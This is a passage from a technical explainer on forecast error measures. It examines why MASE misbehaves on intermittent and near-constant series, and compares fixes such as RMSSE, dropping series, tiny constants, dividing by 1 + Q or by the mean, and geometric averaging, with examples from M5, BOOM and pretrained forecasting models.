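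Prestwich and colleagues also used real data, 24 months of sales for 8,727 spare parts from an Irish inventory company. A part sold in about 24% of months. On MAE relative to the naive forecast, the all-zero forecast scored 0.623, far better than the best version of Croston's method (0.971) and exponential smoothing (1.010). Squared errors gave the expected order, with Croston's method at 0.718, exponential smoothing at 0.728 and zeros at 0.788. These figures cover only 2,202 of the parts. The researchers dropped every part whose average sales had more than tripled, or fallen by more than two thirds, between the first year and the second. They did this after their own proposed measures had often ranked exponential smoothing first on the full data.

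Those proposed measures compare each forecast with the average rate of sales instead of the actual sales in each period. A version of MASE does the same. In the first simulation, the MAE calculated this way was 0.032 for Croston's method, 0.074 for exponential smoothing and 0.201 for always forecasting zero. The true average is known in a simulation, but for real sales somebody has to estimate it, and the ranking of methods can depend on how they do so. On the spare parts, one of the new measures ranked exponential smoothing above Croston's method when the estimate was a constant average, but below it when the estimate was a trend line.

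### A model that scores the same as no rain

Large neural networks face the same problem. *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?* (Yang, Sehgal and Bayati, 2026) tested whether Chronos, a family of pretrained forecasting models, did better on daily records from American rain gauges that had been in its training data. Each model forecast 64 days of rainfall from the previous 512, in each of 1,654 windows.

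About 73% of the days were dry. A forecast of no rain at all had an average MASE of 0.6398, the same as the Chronos model with 46 million parameters. Model size made almost no difference. Yang and colleagues compared the smallest model (20 million parameters) with each of the larger ones (up to 709 million), and in every comparison the two MASEs were identical on at least 97.3% of windows.

Chronos generates many possible outcomes for each day, and the evaluation scores their median. If fewer than half of them include rain, the median is zero. A model that predicts a 45% chance of rain one day and 5% the next therefore gets the same score as one that predicts the same chance, below 50%, for both. Yang and colleagues switched to Chronos's training loss, which depends on the whole range of predicted outcomes. They still used the MASE of an all-zero forecast to measure how hard each window was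 to forecast, because it requires no model. They advise that anyone choosing a measure first check that it changes when the model does.

If 1 were the standard, 0.64 would be a good score. It is so low because the naive forecast is wrong twice for an isolated rainy day, once when the rain arrives and once when it has gone, while the all-zero forecast is wrong only once. If every rainy day fell between two dry ones, Q would be twice the average daily rainfall, and forecasting zero would score 0.5 in a test period as wet as the training period. Real rainy days often follow one another, which makes the day-to-day changes smaller relative to the rainfall and raises the score.

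### Squaring the errors

The root mean squared scaled error, RMSSE, is built like MASE but with squares:

RMSSE = √( mean of (y − f)² over the test period / mean of (y(t) − y(t − 1))² over the training period )

It keeps the properties shown above for MASE. A change of units multiplies both averages by a², which cancels, and b drops out as before. Unlike MASE, it rewards forecasting the mean, because the expected squared error of a forecast f is the variance of the outcomes plus (mean − f)². For the product that sells 10 units on four days out of ten, forecasting the mean of 4 gives an expected squared error of 24, and forecasting 0 gives 40.

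In a worked example from R-bloggers' *Are you sure you’re precise?* (2019), MAE and mean squared error rank two forecasts of the same 50 test values differently. The all-zero forecast has a lower MAE than the average of the training data, 12.4 against 15.4, but a higher mean squared error, 418 against 265.

This is why the fifth Makridakis competition, M5, used RMSSE. Entrants had to forecast daily unit sales at Walmart, 28 days ahead, and M5 was the first competition in the series to include intermittent data. Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos explain in *The M5 Accuracy competition* (2020) that absolute errors would have favoured methods with forecasts close to zero, although the aim was to forecast average sales. They rejected relative errors because the benchmark's error can be zero.

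Another reason is that the organizers added up entrants' forecasts for 30,490 combinations of product and store to get forecasts for departments, stores, states and the whole company, making 42,840 series in all. The mean of a total is the sum of the means, but medians don't add up this way. If every product in a store sells on fewer than half of all days, each product's median daily sales are zero, so the median forecasts sum to zero even if the store sells thousands of items a day.

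Because many products went on sale partway through the data, the organizers calculated each denominator only from the product's first day with a sale. Including the earlier days would have added a long run of zero changes, which would have shrunk the denominator and raised the product's score. The organizers also weighted each series by its dollar sales over the last 28 days of the training period, so that the result would reflect what matters to a retailer. Without weights, a slow-selling hobby item would count as much as a popular food under a scale-free measure.

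When errors are squared, a few large misses can decide the result. *A Look at the Evaluation Setup of the M5 Forecasting Competition* (Hewamalage, Montero-Manso and colleagues, including Hyndman, 2021) measured how much the ranking of methods changes between similar datasets, and found the M5 setup less reliable than other measures. So the squared version rewards forecasts of the right quantity for sales data, but may need more series or longer tests to produce a stable ranking.

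In their guide for data scientists, Hewamalage and colleagues still recommend RMSSE over MASE for intermittent series. They also report a disagreement over how much the choice matters for other series. Stephan Kolassa argued in 2020 that a forecaster who will be scored on several measures should submit a separate forecast for each, since the mean and median of a skewed distribution differ. Koutsandreas and others found in 2021 that with large samples the same methods come out best under most measures, and that training with one measure and scoring with another makes little difference. The two positions are compatible if most series, unlike intermittent ones, are roughly symmetric.

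### Training with a scale-free loss

Training a model on many series at once raises the problem of scale before there are any forecasts to score. Most neural forecasting models first standardize each series, for example by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, s, and then forecast in these standardized units. The developers have to decide whether to calculate the training loss in those units or convert the forecast back to the original units first.

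*Scale-Invariant Training for Time Series Foundation Models* (Stepka, Potosnak and colleagues, 2026) analyzes how calculating the loss in original rather than standardized units affects training. Converting back to original units multiplies each error by the series' standard deviation, s, so it multiplies the loss by s for absolute errors and by s² for squared errors. The gradient, which determines how far each training step moves the model, is multiplied by the same factor. Under squared errors, a series with a standard deviation of 10 therefore has 100 times as much influence as one with a standard deviation of 1, even if the two look identical once standardized. When the loss is in standardized units, multiplying any training series by a positive number doesn't affect training, because the number cancels out as it does in MASE. Among 21 pretrained models whose practice Stepka and colleagues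 could establish, 14 calculated the loss in original units and 7 in standardized units.

They first tested the effect on three artificial sine waves, the largest about ten times the size of the smallest. With squared errors in original units, the model learned the largest wave about 50 times faster than the smallest, while with the standardized loss it learned all three at a similar pace. They then took eight real datasets and multiplied different subsets of them by 10. With the loss in original units, a dataset's average error during training was 26.8% lower when it had been multiplied, compared with a difference of less than 0.002% with the standardized loss.

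The main experiment trained four kinds of model from scratch with each loss, keeping the data, their order and the starting point the same. The standardized loss gave a lower MASE in all 24 combinations of model and benchmark, by an average of 18.8% on GIFT-Eval and 21.9% on the M-competition data. PatchTST accounts for much of that average. Its MASE fell by 46% to 58% on the three M-competition datasets, while that of Moirai-2.0 fell by 5% to 10%. Even with the standardized loss, the version of TimesFM-2.5 trained in this experiment did worse than the seasonal naive forecast on five of the six benchmarks.

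Stepka and colleagues also trained five smaller networks on less varied collections, with a separate model for yearly data, monthly data and so on. In these tests, the standardized loss lowered MASE in 16 of 20 comparisons, but by only 1.9% on average.

Part of the gain comes from training on a loss that resembles the score. MASE divides each series' errors by Q, which tends to be large where the standard deviation is large, so training in standardized units optimizes something close to MASE. The weighted quantile loss, which scores several points of the predicted distribution, also improved in 21 of the 24 main comparisons, but it is scale-free too. A company that wants to minimize its total error in units or dollars has a reason to give large series more weight. Hewamalage and colleagues make this point about sales data, where they see little sense in removing the scale for training if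 the final evaluation restores it.

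## Why MASE fails on constant and near-constant series

MASE is scale-free because it divides by the naive scale Q, but this division also causes its worst failures. If the training values never change, Q is zero and MASE is undefined. If they rarely change, Q is so small that even a small error gets a very large score.

### When Q is zero

Q is an average of absolute differences, none of which can be negative, so it is zero only if every difference is zero. With lag m, MASE is therefore undefined when

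y(t) = y(t − m) for every t from m + 1 to T

With lag 1, this means all the training values are equal. With a seasonal lag, the series only has to repeat exactly from one season to the next. Suppose a railway station has 40 scheduled trains on every weekday, 30 on Saturdays and 20 on Sundays. The number changes by 5.7 a day on average, so lag 1 works, but with lag 7 every difference is zero.

There may also be no differences to average. A single year of monthly data has no two values 12 months apart, and gaps can have the same effect on a longer series. *Hopformer* calculates Q only from pairs with no missing values, and counts MASE as undefined if there are no such pairs.

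Suppose Q is zero because a series is 50 throughout the training period, and the series stays at 50 in the test period. A forecast of 50 has no error, so its MASE is 0/0, which is undefined. Forecasts of 50.1 and 5,000 have positive errors, and dividing these by zero gives a MASE that most software reports as infinity. MASE therefore can't rank the two forecasts, although their MAEs are 0.1 and 4,950. Some software also skips undefined values when averaging but keeps infinite ones. The perfect forecast is then left out of its method's average, while the forecast of 50.1 makes its method's average infinite.

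### When Q is tiny but positive

An infinite average is at least hard to overlook. A tiny positive Q is more dangerous because the result looks like an ordinary score.

Suppose the training period has 101 values, all of them 50 except for a single 51 somewhere in the middle. That gives 100 changes, of which one is a rise of 1, one is a fall of 1 and the other 98 are zero, so Q is 2/100, or 0.02. A test error of 1 now gives a MASE of 50, although it is only 2% of the usual level of the series. (If the 51 had been the very first or last value, there would have been only one change, and the same error would have scored 100.)

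Now add 99 ordinary series and compare two methods on the whole collection.

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| MASE on each ordinary series | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Test MAE on the flat series | 0.5 | 1 |
| MASE on the flat series | 25 | 50 |
| Average MASE, all 100 series | 1.042 | 1.094 |

Method B's errors are 25% smaller than method A's on 99 of the 100 series, yet its average MASE is higher. Its MASE is 0.2 lower on each of those 99 series, a total of 19.8, but 25 higher on the flat series. Both averages are above 1, although both methods score well below 1 on every series except the flat one.

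Average MASE is a weighted average of the test MAEs in which each series has weight 1/Q. The flat series has a weight of 50, so cutting its MAE by 0.01 improves the average as much as lowering MASE by about 0.005 on each of the other 99 series. Tuning a method for the lowest average MASE therefore means working mostly on the flat series, even though probably nobody needs a forecast for it. The same weights apply when MASE is the training loss. *A Trainable Reconciliation Method for Hierarchical Time-Series* (Burba and Chen, 2021) used MASE to train neural networks and warned that it may be unstable if some series are almost constant.

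*A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) reports an extreme case from real data. The paper compares thirteen forecasting methods on data published after the release of every pretrained model tested, including 47 hourly series from the Danish electricity grid. One of these series is the hydroelectric output of an area with no hydroelectric plants. The paper describes this series as zero throughout but also as near-constant. Since the series produced finite scores, its Q was presumably tiny but not exactly zero.

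The models received 2,016 hours of history, which gives 1,992 differences at a lag of 24. Suppose one reading in the middle was 0.000001 and all the others were zero. Two differences would then be nonzero, and Q would be about one billionth. An average error of 0.1 units would give a MASE of about 100 million, which would add about 2 million to the average of 47 series. A forecast of zero would have been exactly right, but a neural network trained on many series at once can easily predict slightly more than zero for a constant series.

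The hydroelectric series raised two neural networks' average MASE for the whole group into the millions. Without it, the networks trained on the group averaged 1.2 and 1.4. Moghadasi and Ghaderi also ranked the methods on each series and averaged the ranks, which led to the same conclusion with or without the hydroelectric series.

### Why more series need not help

Adding more series doesn't reliably solve the problem, because a larger collection will usually contain more flat series too. In the example with two methods, 126 ordinary series instead of 99 would be enough to put method B ahead if there were still only one flat series. But if one series in every 100 is like the flat one, method B loses however many series there are.

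A larger collection is also likely to contain a series that is flatter still. Suppose the values of Q across all series have a positive density near zero, meaning that the density is at least some number c > 0 everywhere between 0 and a small number d. The part of the expected value of 1/Q that comes from series with Q between ε and d is then at least

∫ c/q dq from ε to d = c × log(d/ε)

As ε approaches zero, this grows without limit, so the expected value of 1/Q is infinite. If the test errors don't shrink with Q, the expected MASE is also infinite, and the sample average doesn't converge to a finite value as the sample grows.

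To see what this looks like in practice, suppose Q is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and every test MAE is 1. Half of all series then have a MASE below 2. The average over a sample is much higher, and it keeps rising:

| Series in the sample | Typical (median) average MASE |
|---|---|
| 100 | 6.4 |
| 10,000 | 11.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 15.6 |

The largest score in a sample is typically about 1.4 times the number of series, so the series with that score adds about 1.4 to the average whether the sample has 100 series or a million.

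Hyndman and Koehler made the same argument against relative errors in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, noting that such errors have an undefined mean and infinite variance. The argument applies less strongly to MASE, because Q averages many naive errors and is tiny only if all of them are. If a series has k independent changes, the probability that Q falls below a small number q shrinks in proportion to q to the power k, and the expected value of 1/Q is finite when k is 2 or more. The problem therefore comes from collections that mix highly variable series with nearly constant ones, and rarely from chance within a single series.

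Even a near-constant series can have an ordinary MASE if it changes as little in the test period as it did in training. Take a spare part that sold one unit in 24 months of training data. With lag 1, Q is 2/23, or 0.087. If the part again sells one unit in the next 12 months, a forecast of zero has an MAE of 1/12, or 0.083, and a MASE of 0.96. MASE becomes very large only when the test errors are large compared with the changes in the training data, either because the series starts to move or because the method misses values that the naive forecast would have got right.

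In recorded data, a positive Q can't be arbitrarily small. If a firm counts sales in whole units, the smallest positive value of Q is 1/(T − m), so the expected value of 1/Q is finite. This limit offers little protection, though, because with 2,000 training values a series can still have a weight of about 2,000. A longer history makes Q less likely to be exactly zero, but it also lowers the smallest positive value Q can take.

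### How Q becomes small

**Rare spikes.** Some quantities change only when something unusual happens. *This Time is Different* (2025) introduces BOOM, a forecasting benchmark built from data from monitoring computer systems, in which many series are flat apart from infrequent spikes. Seasonal series can behave this way too. If the railway station runs its Sunday timetable on one Monday in a year, two of the 358 weekly differences are 20 and the rest are zero. Q is then 0.11, and a forecast that is off by one train scores 9.

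**Short training periods.** Davydenko and Fildes (2016), in *Forecast Error Measures*, attribute the outliers in MASE to division by small naive errors, which they say are likely in short series. For a product that sells only occasionally, Q is exactly zero if the training period has no sales. If the product sells in a given share of months and the months are independent, the chance of this is as follows.

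| Share of months with a sale | 12 months of training | 24 months | 60 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7% | 0.5% | almost 0 |
| 10% | 28% | 8% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 54% | 29% | 5% |

The 20% in the first row is the lower of the two rates of sale that Prestwich and colleagues used in their main simulations. If 1,000 parts all sold at that rate, about 70 would have no sale in a 12-month training period. In a real warehouse with the same average rate, the number would probably be higher, because the slowest parts sell much less often than the average.

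**Rounding.** Suppose the temperature of a server room drifts between 20.1 and 20.4 degrees. A sensor that records tenths of a degree might give a Q of 0.1, but one that records whole degrees shows 20 every time, so Q is zero. Rounding can also raise Q. If the temperature hovers around 20.5, the whole-degree sensor keeps switching between 20 and 21, so the recorded changes are larger than the real ones.

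Rounding errors in computer arithmetic can also turn a zero Q into a tiny positive one. In double-precision arithmetic, adding ten readings of 0.1 gives 0.9999999999999999, so their average differs from 0.1 in the seventeenth decimal place. A series of hourly averages may therefore look constant on the screen but have a positive Q. A program that only checks whether Q equals zero will then return a score in the trillions or higher.

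**A stable history followed by a change of level.** Suppose a factory's electricity use has been close to 50 units a day, with an average daily change of 0.1 over 100 changes. Tomorrow a second production line opens and use jumps to about 80. A forecaster who knows about the new line predicts the new level with an average error of 4 units and gets a MASE of 40. The naive forecast misses by about 30 and scores about 300. MASE ranks the two forecasts correctly on this series, but in an average over many series, a score of 40 makes a very good forecast look very bad.

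If the same forecaster starts a day later, the training period includes the jump. The changes now sum to 10 + 30 = 40 over 101 steps, which raises Q to 0.4, so an average error of 4 units scores 10 instead of 40. Prestwich and colleagues repeat a similar objection from earlier work, that two series with identical forecasts and test values can get different scores because their histories differ. Hewamalage and colleagues illustrate the problem with a series whose level changes exactly where the test period begins. The model has a smaller error than the seasonal naive forecast over the test period, even though its MASE is above 1, which suggests it did worse.

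### How much the failure matters

In his 2006 article for practitioners, Hyndman named only one case in which MASE is infinite or undefined, which is when all historical observations are equal. Prestwich and colleagues say the same. NumXL's *MASE Mean Absolute Scaled Error*, a help page for statistical software, calls this case trivial and describes MASE as resistant to outliers.

This correctly describes when the lag-1 version is undefined. It is wrong for the seasonal version, which NumXL's page also defines, because the train timetable is not constant and still has a Q of zero. It also leaves out near-constant series, on which MASE is defined but close to useless in an average. The series with 100 values of 50 and one of 51 is not constant, but it determined the result of the comparison between methods A and B.

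Later authors have been more cautious. Hewamalage and colleagues describe a history of equal values, such as all zeros, as rare but possible in short intermittent series. Burba and Chen call MASE undefined for constant series and unstable for almost constant ones, but they also list stability for values close to zero among its advantages. Both can be true, because MASE can handle values near zero as long as the changes between them are not also near zero. By 2026, papers such as *Hopformer* and *Beyond Static Leaderboards* covered the case Q = 0 in their definitions of MASE.

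Hyndman and Koehler gave some evidence of this danger. They noted that consecutive equal values occur very often in real data, and each such pair adds a zero to the sum used to compute MASE's denominator. But Q becomes tiny only if nearly all the changes are zero or very small. MASE improved on the measures it replaced, although Hyndman and Koehler discussed its weaknesses too briefly.

Near-constant series are much more common in some kinds of data than in others. Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that MASE can run into numerical problems when Q approaches zero, but report finding no such case among the 100 forecasting tasks in their benchmark, *fev-bench*. Moghadasi and Ghaderi excluded one of 2,255 series (about 0.04%) for having fewer than three distinct values, though their rule would miss a near-constant series with three or more. The rate is probably much higher for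 monitoring data, since *A Verifier from the Past* (2026) reports that the seasonal naive forecast scores exactly zero on 663 of BOOM's 7,413 tasks (9%).

Even one near-constant series can distort an average. Moghadasi and Ghaderi excluded only the Danish hydroelectric series, which had raised its group's average about a millionfold.

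## Repairs to the denominator and rules for leaving series out

Anyone who averages MASE over many series has to decide whether to leave out a series whose naive scale Q is zero or close to it, alter Q, or divide by something else. The table applies the common repairs to a test error of 1 unit on two series. The constant series is 50 throughout its training period, so Q is 0. The near-constant series has 100 values of 50 and one 51, so Q is 0.02.

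| Repair | Constant series | Near-constant series |
|---|---|---|
| None | infinite | 50 |
| Drop the series if Q is zero | no score | 50 |
| Add 10⁻⁸ to Q | 100 million | 50 |
| Replace a zero Q with a tiny number | about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ | 50 |
| Divide by 1 + Q | 1 | 0.98 |
| Divide by the training mean | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Dropping series with a Q of zero, adding a tiny constant and replacing a zero all leave the near-constant series with a score of 50, which was enough to put the worse method ahead in a collection of 100 series. Only a different divisor lowers that score, but it also changes the scores of ordinary series.

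### Leaving series out

*Hopformer* leaves a series out of the MASE average if its scale is undefined. This excluded 10 of the 708 series in the paper's six datasets. One was from a simulated sales dataset, for a store whose training sales never changed. The other nine came from a set of 198 series of daily sales by product family at six stores, so the rule removed 4.5% of that dataset's series. The models still forecast all ten, and those forecasts counted towards MAPE wherever it was defined.

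Whether a series is included depends only on the data, not on the forecasts. A rule that uses the forecasts can favour some methods over others. For example, if a program averages whatever scores are available, a method that crashes on the hardest series is scored on an easier set than its rivals. *Hopformer* treats any missing forecast as a failure of the evaluation.

*A Verifier from the Past* shows how an exclusion rule that depends on forecasts can go wrong. Its method alters a series' history in various ways, such as cutting off the oldest part, and forecasts from each version. It tests the alterations on past data and keeps up to three that reduce the error, measured as a percentage of the error without alteration. That percentage is undefined when the unaltered forecast was exactly right, so the method ignores those stretches of the past. An alteration that ruins a perfect forecast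 of a flat stretch is therefore not penalized.

None of these rules affects the near-constant series, because its Q is positive. Moghadasi and Ghaderi's rule, which drops any series with fewer than three distinct values, removes it. The average MASE is then 0.8 for method A and 0.6 for method B, so the better method, B, ranks first. But the number of distinct values doesn't reliably show how much a series varies. The rule would also drop the monthly sales of a spare part that sells either no units or one unit a month, because they take only two distinct values. If the part sells in about half of all months, at random, Q is around 0.5 and MASE works normally.

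A more direct rule would be to drop any series whose Q is below a minimum. The minimum has to be relative to the scale of the series, because otherwise a change of units could change which series are dropped. If the minimum were 0.1% of the series mean, the near-constant series would be dropped, since its Q is 0.04% of its mean. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* applies a similar minimum to a different ratio, which compares the change in a model's forecast with the true change after a series is altered. It includes an altered series in the test only if the true change is large enough to measure. Any such minimum is partly arbitrary, and a series just above it can still have a very large weight.

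The main drawback of leaving series out is that the average then covers only series that move. A model that forecasts 5,000 for a series that has always been 50 is not penalized. Dropping the Danish hydroelectric series made the average readable, but it also removed a real mistake by two neural networks from the comparison. An evaluation that drops series should at least report how many it dropped and how each method did on them in the original units.

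### Tiny constants and large numbers

Adding a constant such as 10⁻⁸ to Q keeps every series in the average. It also lets MASE rank forecasts on a constant series, which it otherwise can't do. If the series stays at 50, forecasts of 50, 50.1 and 5,000 score 0, 10 million and 495 billion.

Replacing a zero denominator with a small constant gives a score whose size is arbitrary. With a constant of 10⁻⁸, an error of 1 on one constant series adds 1 million to the average over 100 series, while with 10⁻⁶ it adds 10,000. Nothing in the data favours either constant, and with both of them the other 99 series have practically no influence on the average.

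The Python forecasting library sktime returns a large number instead of infinity when the training data are constant, because it replaces any Q below about 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ with that value, the gap between 1 and the next double-precision number. Unlike an added constant, this minimum leaves the MASE of every ordinary series unchanged. However, it doesn't reliably catch rounding errors. Near 50, double-precision numbers are about 7 × 10⁻¹⁵ apart, so a series that should be constant at 50 but contains rounding errors can have a Q above the minimum.

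Anyone who reads the individual scores will notice a value of 4.5 × 10¹⁵, but a program that tunes a method to minimize the average will keep running with that value included, whereas an infinite average would stop it.

Constants of this kind are much less of a problem inside a model than in a score, where the scaling is never reversed. A model's inputs only need to be a reasonable size, and the software reverses the scaling when it returns the forecast in the original units. Before training, *Hopformer* standardizes each series for the neural networks and uses 1 in place of a standard deviation of zero. Toto, a forecasting model from the monitoring company Datadog, adds 0.1 to the variance before taking the square root.

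### Dividing by 1 + Q

Burba and Chen trained neural networks to adjust forecasts so that, for example, the forecasts for individual stores add up to the forecast for the country. They used MASE as the training loss, but for data with almost constant series they suggested adding a larger constant to the denominator, dividing the errors by 1 + Q instead of Q. They kept ordinary MASE for the final scores.

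This makes the loss stable because each series' MAE has a weight of 1/(1 + Q), which cannot exceed 1. Under MASE, the near-constant series has a weight of 50. Suppose each of the 99 ordinary series in the earlier comparison has a Q of 10, so that method A's MAE is 8 and method B's is 6. Method A then scores 0.73 on each of them and 0.49 on the near-constant series, while method B scores 0.55 and 0.98. Method B has the lower average, 0.55 compared with 0.72 for method A.

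But the 1 in the denominator is in the units of the data. When Q is much larger than 1, the score is close to MASE, and when Q is much smaller than 1, it is close to the raw MAE. Changing the units can move a series from one case to the other. Take two products that both have a Q of 10 units. On the first, the MAE is 5 for method C and 9 for method D. On the second, it is 10 for C and 5 for D.

| | Method C | Method D |
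|---|---|---|
| First product | 0.45 | 0.82 |
| Second product, in units | 0.91 | 0.45 |
| Average | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Second product, in thousands | 0.010 | 0.005 |
| Average | 0.23 | 0.41 |

Method D scores better if the firm counts both products in units, but method C scores better if it counts the second product in thousands. The same reversal makes averages of raw errors useless for gates and light bulbs. The average MASE is 0.75 for method C and 0.70 for method D in both cases.

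Burba and Chen partly avoided the problem by first dividing each dataset by the average absolute value of its training data. The 1 in the denominator then stands for the dataset's average level, so converting the whole dataset from dollars to euros doesn't change the loss. Within a dataset, however, large series still count for more. One of their datasets has 772 series of electricity use in New York State, from the state total down to types of customer and their providers within a county. If the state total has a Q of 10 and a small local series has a Q of 0.01, and both have a MASE of 0.8, the total contributes 0.73 to the loss and the local series 0.008. Training on this loss would mostly improve forecasts for the upper levels. An electricity company may want that, but the main reason for using MASE is to keep a series' scale from affecting its weight.

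### Dividing by the mean

The MAD/Mean ratio is the MAE, also called the mean absolute deviation (MAD), divided by the mean of the series. Jim Hoover, writing for demand planners in 2006, and Kolassa and Schütz, in 2007, argued for using it instead of MAPE.

If the mean comes from the test period, the ratio is the sum of the absolute errors divided by the sum of the actual values:

MAD/Mean = Σ|y − f| / Σy

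When all the actual values are positive, the MAD/Mean ratio equals the average of the percentage errors weighted by each month's sales, since y × (|y − f| / y) = |y − f|, where y is actual sales and f is the forecast. The weights cancel the division by y that causes problems in MAPE. Suppose sales are 0, 10 and 20 and the forecast is 10 each time. MAPE is undefined because the first month's sales are 0, while the MAD/Mean ratio is 20/30, or 67%.

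The ratio also removes MAPE's bias toward low forecasts. In the earlier example with values between 10 and 50, the forecasts of 22 and 30 have expected absolute errors of 39% and 33% of the mean, so the forecast of 30 scores better. Like MASE, the ratio favors forecasts of the median, so it doesn't help with intermittent series on which a forecast of zero scores best.

On the near-constant series, an error of 1 is 2% of the mean, which is how most people would describe it. The same error on the constant series gets the same score, and a forecast of 5,000 for that series scores 99. But the ratio no longer reflects how hard a series is to forecast. An error of 2% is poor on a series where the naive forecast's average error was 0.04%, as the MASE of 50 shows.

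Hyndman objected in his 2006 article for practitioners that the ratio assumes a stable mean, which series with a trend or a seasonal pattern don't have. Suppose sales rise by 1 unit a month, from 1 to 100 over the training period and then to 112 over the test year. An MAE of 5 in the test year is 9.9% of the training mean, but it would be 6.6% if the firm had kept only the last 50 months of training data. It is 4.7% of mean sales in the test year. Q is 1 with either history, so MASE is 5 in both cases.

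Dividing by the test mean removes the effect of the history, but it brings back the risk of dividing by zero, which MASE was meant to avoid. A spare part that sells nothing in the test period has a test mean of zero, even if it sold regularly before.

The ratio fails on series centred on zero. If a share's monthly returns average 0.1% and the forecasts miss by 5 percentage points, the ratio is 50, but with average returns of −0.1% it is −50, and a worse forecast gets a lower score. As with MAPE, adding a constant to the data also changes the result.

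Dividing by the mean therefore works for flat series only if their level is well away from zero. A part with no sales in training has a mean and a Q of zero. The series that imitated the Danish hydroelectric data was all zeros except for one tiny reading. An average error of 0.1 on that series is about 200 million times the training mean, and this ratio is twice the MASE.

### How the BOOM benchmark handles flat data

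Monitoring data contain many series that are flat at or near zero, so a benchmark built on them needs more than one repair. *This Time is Different* introduced the BOOM benchmark along with Toto. BOOM has about 350 million observations from Datadog's monitoring of its own computer systems, including processor load, memory use, response times and counts of failed requests. The data come in 2,807 groups, each the result of one database query. For example, a query for failed requests by type of error returns one series for each type. The benchmark keeps at most 100 series per query.

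Some of the flatness comes from how the researchers prepared the data. They filled in missing counts with zero, assuming that nothing had happened, and used linear interpolation to fill gaps in other kinds of measurement. They then reserved the last 10% of each series for testing.

BOOM's first rule removes any series that is constant in the period before the test and then changes scale abnormally, because no model could forecast the change meaningfully from such a history. MASE would also be infinite or enormous on these series. The rule is reasonable for comparing models given only past values, but it selects series by what happened in the test period. BOOM therefore contains fewer sudden changes than the systems its data came from, and a model that always predicts a flat series will stay flat looks somewhat safer than it would be in use.

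The second rule moves some queries to a separate evaluation. BOOM's main score divides a model's MASE by the MASE of the seasonal naive forecast on the test data, so it needs two denominators, the naive error in training and the naive error in the test. If either is zero for any series in a query, in any forecast window, the researchers move the whole query to the separate set. One such series can therefore remove up to 99 usable ones from the main score. On the separate set, they report a simple average of the plain MAE. This average is less arbitrary than one over raw bytes and request counts because they had already normalized each series using the first 90% of its values.

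They also report the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which measures the error of a model's whole predicted distribution and equals the absolute error when the model predicts a single number. Lower values are better in every column.

| Model | MASE relative to seasonal naive, main set | MAE, flat set | CRPS, flat set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toto | 0.617 | 0.001 | 0.025 |
| Moirai (base) | 0.710 | 0.000 | 0.003 |
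| TimesFM 2.0 | 0.725 | 0.014 | 0.091 |
| Chronos-Bolt (base) | 0.726 | 0.003 | 0.019 |

Toto is the most accurate model on the main set. On the flat set its central forecasts are nearly perfect, but its CRPS is about eight times Moirai's and the second worst of the ten models tested. The researchers found that Toto predicts too wide a range for at least some flat series, and suspect that the cause is the many large anomalies in its training data. They say wider ranges might be useful for detecting faults, where an overconfident forecast causes false alarms. They would have missed this behavior if they had dropped the flat series.

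The separate set is also hard to interpret. The researchers conclude that all the models handle flat series easily, but they give no reference value for judging an MAE of 0.014, and the naive forecast can't provide one where its own error is zero. The public ranking leaves these results out because, according to *A Verifier from the Past*, it covers only the 6,750 tasks with a nonzero seasonal naive score. A model's published position therefore reflects 91% of the benchmark.

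BOOM's code also replaces any score that is still undefined or infinite with the mean of the remaining scores. In a simple average, this has the same effect as dropping the series. A model whose score was infinite because of a bad forecast therefore gets its average score instead.

Near-constant series can stay in the main set because both rules for the separate set require an exact zero. The series with a single 51 would stay if its test period contained another such blip, since both naive errors would then be small but positive. In *A Verifier from the Past*, the proposed method lowered the overall MASE on BOOM by 1.7% to 5.9%, depending on the model, but with Chronos-2 it raised the MASE of one task by 199%. The largest increases on two other benchmarks, GIFT-Eval and fev-bench, were 8% and 7%. The paper attributes the large increases on BOOM to a small number of near-constant series.

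In a simple average, a few tasks like these could cancel out small improvements on many others. BOOM limits their influence by taking a shifted geometric mean of the scores, which adds a small constant to each score before averaging the logarithms.

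## Averaging across series: arithmetic and geometric means

A test on many series produces one MASE per series, and most evaluators combine these scores with the arithmetic mean. That allowed one flat series to determine the result of the comparison between methods A and B. The geometric mean, which BOOM uses in a modified form, averages the logarithms of the scores. A score of 50 then counts as log(50), or 3.9, and has much less influence.

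### MASE as an arithmetic mean of ratios

In their 2013 study of household goods, Davydenko and Fildes rewrote MASE in a way that makes the averaging visible. Let series i have nᵢ test errors, a test MAE of MAEᵢ and a naive scale of Qᵢ. MASE over the whole collection is the sum of all the absolute scaled errors divided by their number. The errors of series i all have the same divisor, and their absolute values add up to nᵢ × MAEᵢ, so

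MASE = Σ nᵢrᵢ / Σ nᵢ, where rᵢ = MAEᵢ / Qᵢ

This is an arithmetic mean of ratios, weighted by the number of errors in each series. Their example has two series of equal length. The method's MAE is half the benchmark's on one series (r = 1/2) and twice the benchmark's on the other (r = 2). The gain and the loss are equal in proportion, but the mean is 1.25, so the benchmark appears better.

The arithmetic mean of error ratios can make each of two methods look worse than the other. If one method has MAEs of 1 and 2 on two series and the other has MAEs of 2 and 1, the ratios are 1/2 and 2 whichever method is the benchmark. Their mean is 1.25, so each method appears to be 25% worse than the other.

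This happens because even a perfect forecast only lowers the ratio from 1 to 0, while a poor one can raise it without limit. A method that cuts the benchmark's MAE from 10 to 5 lowers the ratio from 1 to 0.5, but one that raises it from 5 to 10 increases the ratio from 1 to 2. Davydenko, Fildes and Trapero Arenas (2010), in *Measuring the Accuracy of Judgmental Adjustments to SKU-level Demand Forecasts*, had already described this as a bias towards overrating the benchmark. With MASE, this bias adds to the effect of any change in difficulty between the training and test periods.

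### Averaging the logarithms

Davydenko and Fildes proposed the average relative MAE, AvgRelMAE, which is a weighted geometric mean:

AvgRelMAE = exp( Σ nᵢ log rᵢ / Σ nᵢ )

Here rᵢ is the relative MAE, so the calculation doesn't use Q. The logarithms of 1/2 and 2 are −0.69 and 0.69, so they cancel and the result is exp(0), or 1. A value of 0.9 means the method's MAE is 10% lower than the benchmark's on average.

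Although the formula contains logarithms, it is scale-free, because any change of units cancels in each ratio before anyone takes the logarithm.

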